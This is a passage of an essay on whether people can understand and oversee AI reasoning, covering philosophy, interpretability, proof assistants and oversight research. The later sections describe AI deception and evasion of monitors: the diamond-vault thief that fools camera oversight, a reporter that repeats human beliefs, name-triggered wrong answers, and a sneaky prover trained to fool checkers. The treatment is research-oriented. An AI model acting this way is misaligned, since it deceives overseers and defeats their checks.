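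The proof is sound, but it covers every possible way of sorting the states, including countless arbitrary ones that no model uses. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to experiments to show which properties models use. But no real model can use an indescribable property, because a model is a finite file whose parameters, together with a short program for running them, describe exactly how it sorts its states. Likewise, if researchers can reliably locate a structure, their instructions for doing so are a finite description of it. Any candidate that passed the paper's tests would therefore not be one of the indescribable properties covered by the proof.

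The argument also applies to human brains. If the voltage of a neuron can be any real number, a brain has indescribable properties too, and so does a mercury thermometer. Yet nobody concludes from this that people have thoughts they could never explain to one another.

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model has only a finite number of states, N. Each state can either have a property or lack it, so there are 2^N possible properties, or eight for a model with three states. Every property has a finite description, such as a list of the states that have it. The remaining question is how long the description must be.

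Three activations stored in 16 bits each have 2 to the power of 48 possible combined states, or about 281 trillion. Specifying an arbitrary property of these states takes one bit per state, about 35 terabytes in all, and most such properties have no description that is much shorter. GPT-3's parameters take up only 350 gigabytes, a hundredth as much. If GPT-3 sorted its states by one of these properties, its parameters would be a description of that property, and they are far too small for that. GPT-3 therefore can't use a typical property of even three of its activations.

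The cardinality argument shows that no language can describe every distinction one could draw among the states of an idealized model, but it doesn't show that a trained model uses any distinction people can't describe or understand. The finite version leaves a more practical problem, because people can't use a 350-gigabyte description, and counting subsets can't show whether a shorter one exists.

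### Bats and closed minds

Philosophers asked whether some facts lie beyond human concepts long before language models existed. In 1974 Thomas Nagel argued in *What is it like to be a bat?* that people can know a great deal about a bat's sonar without knowing what the bat's experience is like. He concluded that there may be facts that no human language can express, and that people can have good reason to believe such facts exist without being able to state them.

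That last step also applies to machines. Researchers could have strong evidence that a representation draws a real distinction before they could say what the distinction was. But Nagel's reason for thinking that we cannot understand the bat's experience does not apply to a model's representations. He argued that every experience is essentially connected with a single point of view, which an objective description leaves out. He also denied that we can analyse experience in terms of functional states, because a robot might have the same states and experience nothing. A representation in a model is a functional state, defined by what activates it and what it does. Researchers can discover both through measurement and experiment, as they have for the bat's sonar, without settling whether the model has experiences.

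In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though that property exists. Closure can be relative, meaning that some minds can solve a problem that others can't. For example, people can do elementary arithmetic, but armadillos can't.

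McGinn's point that minds differ in what they can grasp applies well to machines. Nothing guarantees that the way human minds form concepts is good enough for every problem. A machine that formed concepts differently might grasp things that people can't.

However, McGinn relied on features of consciousness to argue that people are closed to something in particular, the property of the brain that explains consciousness. People can find their experiences by looking inward, but not the link between those experiences and the brain. When they look at the brain, they find only things laid out in space, and McGinn argued that explaining such physical data never requires a concept that would also explain consciousness.

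Neither obstacle arises with a model's representations. Researchers want to explain how activations affect later activations and the output, and they can record all of these. It also doesn't matter that nobody can sense activations directly. McGinn himself wrote that "perceptual closure does not entail cognitive closure", because people can form hypotheses about things they can't perceive, as they did with molecules.

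McGinn also held that the limit does not depend on size or complexity. He thought the true theory of consciousness might be quite simple, and that a larger brain that formed concepts in the same way would be no better at finding it. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect a model to become incomprehensible just because it gets larger.

Even the original thesis has critics. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, regards it as an intuition rather than an argument. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Vlerick and Boudry dispute the inference from limits of human psychology to limits of human knowledge. Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could make sense of a set of concepts wholly untranslatable into our own.

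### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues for two limits on what people can learn about advanced AI. The first, unexplainability, is that some of an AI's decisions have no explanation that is both 100 percent accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that no human can completely understand any 100 percent accurate explanation of certain decisions.

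Yampolskiy illustrates the problem with a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to grant a mortgage. An explanation that included every fact and every parameter would be accurate but useless. One that gave only the two most important facts would be easy to follow, but Yampolskiy calls it inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed.

He generalizes this by treating explanation as lossless compression, where an explanation must be shorter than the model but keep everything relevant to the decision. By the counting argument given earlier, no method can shorten every string without losing information. An AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain briefly, but then it would sometimes have to pass over the best one.

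The weakest premise is that an explanation must be 100 percent accurate, which in practice means including everything that contributed. Suppose an applicant needs 600 points and scores 520, mainly because of a low income and several missed payments, and the other 98 facts could have added at most 30 points whatever their values. Citing only the income and missed payments is incomplete, but it correctly explains why the application failed. The same explanation could mislead an applicant who scored 595. Whether a short explanation is good enough depends on the decision, and one can often check.

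The compression argument also has the same gap as the cardinality argument: it covers all possible strings, not just those that training produces.

Yampolskiy's other arguments are weaker. He suggests that no person could understand a concept that required an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ compares people with one another and does not measure how difficult a concept is. He also applies Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI by treating decisions as statements and explanations as proofs. The theorem implies that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in a given formal system. But when a program reaches a decision, the record of its steps proves that it would reach that decision, so every decision a program actually reaches has a proof of this kind, though the proof may be far too long to read.

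In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy repeats both definitions and argues that because a human mind has a finite number of possible states, it can't fully understand a mind that has many more. This assumes that understanding something requires a separate mental state for each of its states, but a child who can count has learned a rule that covers infinitely many numbers.

Later work has made part of the argument rigorous using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) reports that any explanation with lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must be wrong about some of the model's behaviour. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) finds that if a model matches the true pattern of its data exactly, a completely faithful explanation of the model can't be shorter than the shortest description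 of that pattern. The paper adds that this simple argument can't show clearly how the required length changes as the model's predictions get worse.

Such results concern perfect explanations. They do not show how much accuracy a short explanation must lose, which could vary widely between models. A small loss may be harmless when explaining a mortgage decision, but it may matter for a property such as honesty, because the explanation could be wrong in exactly the cases where the model deceives people. If an explanation holds for 99.9 percent of inputs and a model answers 100 million questions a day, the explanation will be wrong for about 100,000 of those answers.

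## The view that people can learn any concept a machine has

Human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving at low speeds and have hardly changed in the past 40,000 years. Yet people now rely on a theory of curved space-time whenever they use satellite navigation. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) warns against ruling out such advances. It suggests that scientists from another planet who visited 40,000 years ago might have reported that humans would never understand curved space-time.

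Some philosophers and scientists think people could learn a machine's concepts, given enough time and the right tools. There are at least four arguments for this view, and some, if sound, would prove much more than others.

### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch makes the boldest argument for this view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He holds that human brains are universal computers, meaning that they can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Laptops and supercomputers are also universal in this sense, so they differ only in speed and memory.

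*David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, reproduces Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If people lack something that no tool could supply, then part of the world has no explanation, and he considers that claim equivalent to an appeal to the supernatural. He concludes that people can explain anything that can be explained. He also tentatively assumes that any true AI would, like people, be a general-purpose explainer.

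Participants in the discussion object that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. A small child could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, which underlies computer chips, without knowing why anyone would want to. The child would have all the computing ability the task requires.

If Deutsch replies that he never equated explaining with computing, the universality of computers no longer supports his conclusion, which then has to rest on the second half of the dilemma. But something that people could never explain might still have an explanation, with nothing supernatural about it, that a different kind of mind could grasp. Deutsch can exclude this possibility only by assuming that any mind able to explain some things can explain everything, which is the point in dispute. Looking for counterexamples can't settle the matter either, since nobody can list the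 concepts that people are unable to form.

### Whether anyone could recognise an untranslatable concept

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, asks what could count as evidence of a wholly alien way of thinking. A conceptual scheme is a system of categories for organising experience. Davidson treats two languages as sharing a scheme if people can translate between them, so a wholly alien scheme would belong to a language that nobody could translate at all.

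Suppose strange creatures make noises, and someone suggests the noises are an untranslatable language. To count the noises as speech, listeners must think that the creatures have beliefs and intend to express them. But listeners can't work out what a creature believes in any detail without understanding some of what it says. Evidence that the noises are speech is therefore also evidence that people can translate some of them.

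An interpreter would not help. Davidson imagines that people can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. English speakers would know about Plutonian only because a Saturnian had apparently told them he was translating it, and they would have reason to wonder whether they had understood him.

Davidson argues that an alien scheme can't be described as a set of sentences that are mostly true but untranslatable, because people have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation. For example, the English sentence "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. To say the same of a foreign sentence, an English speaker must put its translation after "if and only if", which is impossible if the sentence can't be translated.

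This argument is strongest against the claim that translation could fail completely. Davidson accepts that one language may have words with no equivalent in another, and that people can identify such gaps when they can translate most of the surrounding language. A concept that only machines have could be such a gap. Pierucci and colleagues expect human and model concepts to overlap a great deal, so their claim could be true even if Davidson is right.

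Researchers who study models also have evidence that Davidson's listeners lack, because they can show what a pattern in the activations does before anyone has translated it. Davidson might reply that the researchers have found a cause but haven't yet shown that it is a concept, but a representation need not be part of a language.

*In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that Davidson equivocates when he infers from the absence of untranslatable languages that there are no alternative conceptual schemes. Davidson himself warned against concluding that all speakers share a single scheme, because if nobody can make sense of the claim that schemes differ, nobody can make sense of the claim that they are the same.

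People might not understand a machine's reasoning even if it were completely translated. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, describes a child who knows the rules of chess and asks why a player has resigned. The players explain, and show on the board, that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child can't follow, and tests show that this child will only ever follow such explanations in simple positions. Yet the explanation uses only concepts the child already has, such as a king and a move. People might similarly have every concept in a translated account of a machine's reasoning and still be unable to put them together. Participants in the study by Halford and colleagues had a similar difficulty, since they knew what each variable meant but could not interpret a five-way interaction.

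### Reasoning about what nobody can picture

Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry make a more modest argument in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, which distinguishes two ways understanding can fail. People are representationally closed to a property if they could never produce a true theory of it, and psychologically closed to a theory if they could never grasp it intuitively. McGinn's description of how the head spins when people think about consciousness is at most evidence of psychological closure. Quantum mechanics suggests that people can be psychologically closed to a theory without being representationally closed to what it describes. Hardly anyone finds it intuitive that a particle can be in two places at once, but physicists use the theory to make extremely accurate predictions.

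Grasping an idea intuitively doesn't guarantee that it's true either. Astronomers understood Ptolemy's model, in which the sun goes around the earth, and it was wrong. An explanation of an AI system can also seem obviously right immediately and be wrong.

Boudry and his co-authors give the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, as another example. Nobody can picture one as easily as a cube, but anyone can work out its properties. Each corner of a square corresponds to a pair of binary digits, 00, 01, 10 or 11, and each edge joins two corners that differ in one digit. A cube needs three digits and a tesseract four, so a tesseract has 2⁴ = 16 corners. Each corner has four edges, one for each digit that can change. Since every edge joins two corners, there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges. Someone who reasons this way meets the definition of understanding, even without a mental picture.

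Boudry and colleagues add that people can keep extending what they can represent. Instruments turn radio waves into something visible, and scientists use mathematical models to predict the climate, which no unaided mind could do. Scientists also divide work among themselves, as the designers of an airliner do. Metaphors can build on one another. Newton explained how a planet orbits the sun by comparing it with a cannonball fired from a mountain, and physicists later compared the atom with the solar system. People can also develop new intuitions. For example, experts in quantum mechanics can often sense that an answer is wrong before they calculate the right one.

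Proponents of this view expect any limit on human knowledge to make each advance take more effort than the last, without ever making further progress impossible. They argue that anyone who claims a problem is permanently beyond people has to show that no combination of tools, including tools nobody has invented yet, would bring people closer to a solution.

The tesseract, however, is easy in the most important respect, because a few digits describe it completely. A copy of GPT-3's parameters also represents the model accurately, but having the copy doesn't make anyone understand the model. Boudry and colleagues accept that people may never fully comprehend some theories, and that science could progress beyond human comprehension. Even a concept that people could eventually learn may take longer to learn than they have. Physicists have had about a century to develop a feel for quantum mechanics,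 while AI companies often replace a model within a year.

### Summaries that the world favours

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth put forward around 2021, is about which concepts machines actually form. None of the arguments so far has depended on that.

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules. Their collisions quickly scramble the details of their motion, so the path of any one molecule has almost no predictable effect on the other side of the room. A few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, carry nearly all the information that matters at a distance. If X is the detailed state of the air, Y is whatever happens farther away, and f(X) is the summary, then

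P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

Someone who knows only the summary can predict distant events as well as someone who knows the position and speed of every molecule.

Wentworth hypothesises that most of the physical world can be summarised in this way, that everyday human concepts are largely such summaries, and that many different kinds of mind would find the same ones. If so, a machine and a person who study the same part of the world will tend to form similar concepts, however differently they are built. If the machine forms a concept first, the person can learn it by studying the same things.

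The equation holds only for a particular choice of Y. Temperature is a good summary for someone deciding whether to open a window, but a machine that could track individual molecules and had a reason to do so would also need other concepts. The hypothesis is therefore most convincing for minds that observe the world at a similar scale and need to predict similar things.

Language models may not meet that condition. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* argues that a model trained on human text gains much more from learning how people decide whether something is a tree, including their mistakes about convincing fakes, than from learning what really is a tree. The model's input also differs from a person's. One common way of splitting text assigns four unrelated tokens to the word "tree", depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space comes before it. The essay predicts that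 the concepts of more capable models will move further from human ones, though it allows that some abstractions may be universal enough to survive. Researchers have begun to test both sides' predictions by comparing the representations of different models.

### A network that adds by turning numbers into angles

People have worked out at least one algorithm that a network learned on its own and that few people would have thought of. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network trained to add whole numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which leaves a remainder of 37.

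The researchers trained the network on about 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It first memorised those answers, and only much later began to answer the other sums correctly. The training included no instructions for adding. When the researchers examined the network's parameters, they found that it was using trigonometry.

An ordinary clock, which adds modulo 12, shows the idea. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 o'clock is at 270 degrees and 5 hours is a turn of 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, a full circle plus 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The network works with the sines and cosines of such angles, and combines them using two identities taught in school:

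cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 9 + 5 on the clock, A is 270 degrees and B is 150 degrees:

cos(A + B) = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

The only angle on the circle with this cosine and sine is 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The calculation multiplies and adds a few numbers without adding 9 and 5 directly.

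To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate a score. If C is the candidate's angle, the score is

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

This equals 1 for the right candidate and less for every other. On the clock, the right answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 positions on a single circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1. The network avoids this problem by using five circles at once. Adding 1 moves the angle by 14/113 of a full turn on one circle, and by 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the first circle, but if all five circles count equally, its total is only about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

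Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account in several ways. They broke the numbers representing each input into waves of different frequencies and found that a handful of frequencies accounted for nearly all of them. Most units in the middle of the network computed the kinds of products that the identities require, and the scoring formula explained about 95 percent of the variation in the network's output. The network did much worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies, but removing every frequency except those five did no harm. They could therefore say what the parts stood for and predict what would happen if they were removed, as the definition of understanding requires.

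The result shows that people can understand at least one strange algorithm that no person designed, but it is weak evidence of how often they could do so. The network had a single layer and fewer than 250,000 parameters, while GPT-3 has more than 700,000 times as many. The researchers also knew the task and the right answer to every possible question, whereas nobody has a complete list of right answers for drafting a contract or planning an experiment. And although trigonometry is an odd way to add, people had known the identities for centuries, so the researchers recovered an unfamiliar use of familiar concepts, which is easier than learning a concept that nobody has.

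### New words for machine concepts

One proposal is to invent words for machine concepts that match no familiar human one. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and argues that each needs new words for the other's concepts.

They doubt a complete map of a model's circuits would be a substitute. Such a map becomes harder to make as models grow, and even a complete one might not explain much. Biologists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but still don't meaningfully understand how the system works. A good word, by contrast, leaves out most of the detail but keeps enough to be useful in many situations.

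A new word can also keep researchers from assuming that a machine's concept matches the human one. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a network whose activity matched the sentiment of a text fairly well, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues suggest writing the machine's concept as "sentiment" with a small M attached, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has yet worked out.

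In an earlier talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) compared the problem to explaining the Korean word *jeong*, an affection between liking and loving that is never romantic and only grows over time. People who don't know Korean culture need a lot of background to understand the word, but they can learn it.

This comes close to the opposing view that existing language is already sufficient. Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, though the description might be long and cumbersome. They argue for new words on grounds of convenience, which matters a great deal because people can hold only a few chunks of information in mind at once. Someone who had to replace the word "house" with a full description each time would have little room left to think about a houseboat or a courthouse.

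They also accept that having a name for something is different from understanding it, and they expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people at more tasks. Their reason is that people don't yet know how to do what they can't do. That is true, but people can sometimes understand a method they could not have found or carried out themselves, as with the modular-addition network.

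In their view, a new word works best when the concept is just beyond what the learner already knows, so that the learner can understand it with help. Researchers have begun to test the limits of such help in trials with chess grandmasters and with words trained into a language model. In 2016, the program AlphaGo astonished expert players with move 37 of its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Kim suggests that people can perhaps explain the move in retrospect, in pages of detail, but do not know how to apply the idea behind it in other games. A word for that idea might help a champion long before a beginner could understand it. If the idea were beyond champions too, the word would only let them refer to something they did not understand.

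## The view that oversight does not require full understanding

People often check answers they could not easily have found. Someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 1,022,117 may have to try 168 prime numbers before reaching 1,009. Once they have the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, they can confirm it on paper in a minute. On this view, people can likewise safely rely on AI reasoning they can't follow if they can verify the property they care about. In 2022, Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, said he was optimistic partly because he thought evaluation was easier than generation.

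Checking is not always easier, however. In the hospital example, a programmer could hide a leak in the sorting software in a few minutes, but an engineer might need months to rule one out. The view therefore depends on which properties people can check. Mathematics is the most favourable case for it, and mathematicians have argued about the case for half a century.

### A proof that nobody can survey

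The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with the help of a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They then listed nearly 1,500 arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, they used the computer to show that one could replace it with something smaller, colour the reduced map with four colours and extend that colouring to the original. The smallest map would then need only four colours, which is a contradiction.

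The computer calculations in the proof of the four-color theorem took about 1,200 hours, and nobody could have repeated them by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether such an argument is a proof at all. Mathematicians had expected proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a person could read the whole argument and check it. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians with a colleague of unmatched genius called Simon. They check his results at first, but when his arguments become too long, they start to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that mathematicians who appeal to a computer are giving the same kind of justification. People have good evidence that computers are reliable, but that evidence is empirical, so he concluded that accepting the theorem means changing what counts as a proof.

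Paul Teller argued in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying a proof, or reading through it step by step, is a way to check it and not part of what makes it a proof. He thought the computer gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. The history of the four-color theorem partly supports him. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that anyone in the field could survey, but Percy Heawood didn't find the mistake in it until 11 years later. Trust in a proof that people have read also depends on evidence about how reliable the readers are.

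### What a proof assistant certifies

In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, removed most of the remaining doubt about the four-colour theorem by writing the whole proof in a formal language that a program called a proof assistant could check. Lean, a proof assistant that many mathematicians now use, has a fairly small core program that confirms that every step follows from earlier steps and a few axioms. An author can mark a gap with the word "sorry", and Lean reports any proof that still depends on such a gap.

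Checking a proof in Lean is the same kind of audit as the hospital clerk's check of a sorted list. Lean certifies that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people must still check that the statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every prime number between 24 and 28 is a perfect square, because there are no primes in that range. Someone who accidentally wrote conditions that nothing could satisfy could likewise have a proof accepted, even though the theorem would apply to nothing.

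A certificate also does not vouch for an argument written in ordinary language beside the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(x) is 1. When they asked the model to put this argument into Lean, it used the correct factors instead, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who took the certificate as support for the original argument would have trusted a wrong proof of a true theorem.

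### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. They form 372 families of related results, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported from OpenAI's repository that about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs, or about 156 if each family has one main result. In August, OpenAI had published complete Lean proofs for all ten results it announced, according to Quartz (2026).

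In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises further Lean proofs as it obtains them. In the repository, it describes the manuscripts as raw research data and warns that some results without formal proofs could have problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one contained a sign error that also undermined the other two, which depended on it. The blogger thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the three had a Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 other manuscripts. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) consider this normal for mathematics at this level.

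Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious, among the majority without Lean proofs. The more often the model fails, the more chances there are to accept a wrong proof. If it failed on 3,628 of the 4,000 problems, and whoever selected the results mistook one failure in a hundred for a success, about 36 wrong proofs would get through, equal to roughly a tenth of the 372 families. A Lean proof of the right statement removes this risk, regardless of the number of failed attempts.

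The release also shows how much work a formal proof can save. One of the model's papers contains a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues report that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library. A mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true can read those nine lines, check the definition and rely on Lean to verify the proof. Someone has to do this for every result, though, and Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the collection matched the original problems.

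Formal and written proofs can also differ in work of this difficulty. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down after a finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with its Lean version. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a result using four extra derivatives of the input, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the same discrepancy in less than four minutes. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen believes that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

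Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical language, and that doing so is even harder than predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. But this result covers all possible texts, so it does not prevent a mathematician from checking nine particular lines.

Mathematicians disagree about how much a verified result is worth if nobody understands it. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Roberts reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a person who had proved the zeta result would have won a Fields Medal immediately. Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. The Association for Human Mathematics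 (AHM, 2026) rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advances mathematics and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

A week before the release, an advisory group of mathematicians had published recommendations for such cases. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) has a category for papers that nobody yet understands. It asks companies to formalise those proofs as far as possible and to pay for the work of understanding them. The group wants the proofs understood as well as checked because mathematicians expect a paper's author to understand its argument and explain it to colleagues, who may then use the ideas elsewhere. A certificate establishes that a theorem is true but does not show which ideas in the proof would work on another problem.

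Auditors also need access. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, rests on sound mathematical foundations. Hindustan Times reported that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it. Nobody outside the company and this group can verify the proof, let alone understand it.

### Relying on a process that nobody can follow

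Philosophers of science met the same issue in computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. This opacity may be temporary, since the person might learn more. A process is essentially opaque to a person whose nature makes knowing all those elements impossible. A weather simulation that performs trillions of operations is essentially opaque to any unaided human, though not necessarily to a different kind of mind.

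On this definition, people already depend on essentially opaque processes. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that this is reasonable if people have evidence that the processes are reliable, such as software tests, comparisons with measurements and a record of past success. For example, a forecaster can check whether it rains on about 70 percent of the days when a simulation gives a 70 percent chance, even if the forecaster can't follow the simulation's arithmetic.

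In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter points out that millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over more than 70 years, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Doctors rely on trials that measured its effects on patients. Carter still worries about AI discoveries that nobody can interpret, because people must turn a discovery into a treatment or a policy before it is useful. He also notes that metformin came out of a long series of human experiments. His concern is strongest for abstract theories. A company could test an AI-designed drug like any other, even if nobody understood the reasoning behind the design.

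Evidence of this kind comes from cases in which people eventually learned the right answer, as when a forecaster sees whether it rains or a doctor sees whether patients recover. An AI system might behave well in all such cases but badly in cases that people cannot check. Unlike the weather, it might also be able to tell which cases people can check.

### When people can't tell whether the answer is right

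Lean cannot check most questions about an AI system, such as "Is this plan safe?" or "Is the model telling the truth?", because they have no formal statement. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with a story about a vault that protects a diamond.

An AI system operates the vault's locks, alarms and robot arms. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the security cameras will show after a proposed series of actions. Another part searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. The search might find a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. People who watched the footage would approve. The predictor's activations might well represent the theft, because information about the screen helps it predict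 the footage. This is latent knowledge, information that the model uses but does not include in its output.

The obvious remedy is to train another model, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would train it on examples whose answers they know. The reporter could do well on those examples by learning either to translate what the predictor represents into words or to work out what a person who watched the footage would believe. Both methods give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, but when the screen hides the theft, the first gives the answer "no" and the second gives "yes".

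Mistakes in the training examples make this worse. Suppose people label 10,000 examples and the thief has fooled them in 100. A perfect simulator of human judgement would match every label and a perfect translator only 99 percent, so training would reward the simulator for repeating the mistakes.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many remedies and looked for a conceivable situation in which each would fail. For example, people could use other AI tools to label the examples more accurately, but the reporter might learn to simulate people who have those tools. Developers could favour reporters that use less computation, to discourage them from simulating people. However, if the predictor represented the world very differently from humans, translating its representation into human terms might take more computation than simulating a person. The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes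 for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but no proposal fully solved the problem.

The story describes a worst case and does not establish that a real reporter would simulate people. One of several replies is that translation may be easier than the worst case suggests. If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is correct, a predictor would have a fairly simple representation of the diamond's location, and a reporter could learn from ordinary examples to read it. The more machine-only concepts the predictor uses, the weaker this reply becomes.

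Alex Mallen and colleagues found some support for this view in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to make systematic mistakes when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". They then trained probes on the models' activations from "Alice" prompts and applied them to "Bob" prompts, where the models gave wrong answers. On a standard measure of how well a score separates true statements from false ones, the best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 percent when the questions were harder than those used to train the probe. The models therefore still represented many of the right answers while giving wrong ones. But the researchers had created the mistakes themselves and needed to know the correct answers to score the probes, so they could not run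 the same test on a question that everyone gets wrong.

Another reply is to look for unusual causes instead of asking the reporter for an answer. Normally, the predictor predicts a picture of a diamond because there is a diamond in the vault. If it predicts the same picture because a screen is showing one to the camera, a different part of its computation should be responsible. Christiano proposed in 2022 that a monitor could raise an alarm whenever this happens, even if nobody knows what the new cause is. Researchers are still looking for a reliable way for the monitor to distinguish a new cause from a harmless change, such as a new light bulb in the vault. Other researchers are training AI systems to describe activations in words, but people must still find out whether the descriptions are true.

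### Training models to write for weaker checkers

Many answers fall between formal proofs and hidden thefts, and a careful reader can check them if the explanation is clear. Developers can train models to give clear explanations, as Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did with school-level mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*.

Their method uses a small model, the verifier, and a much stronger model, the prover. The prover is rewarded for solutions that the verifier rates as convincing, which must be correct when it plays the "helpful" role and wrong when it plays the "sneaky" role. The researchers then train the verifier to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones and repeat the process. Each round gives the verifier subtler errors to learn from, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that the verifier can accept even after it has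 been trained to catch those errors.

The researchers also asked people to check the solutions in a limited time. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although no people took part in the training. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get answers right, its solutions became harder to check, and people made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model. This supports the view that developers can make a model's work easier to check without making the checker more capable.

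People also became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, because practice at fooling a small model had made the prover better at fooling people. The verifier learned to resist such tricks because the researchers knew the right answer to every problem and could correct the verifier's mistakes. They could not do this for a question like the one about the diamond.

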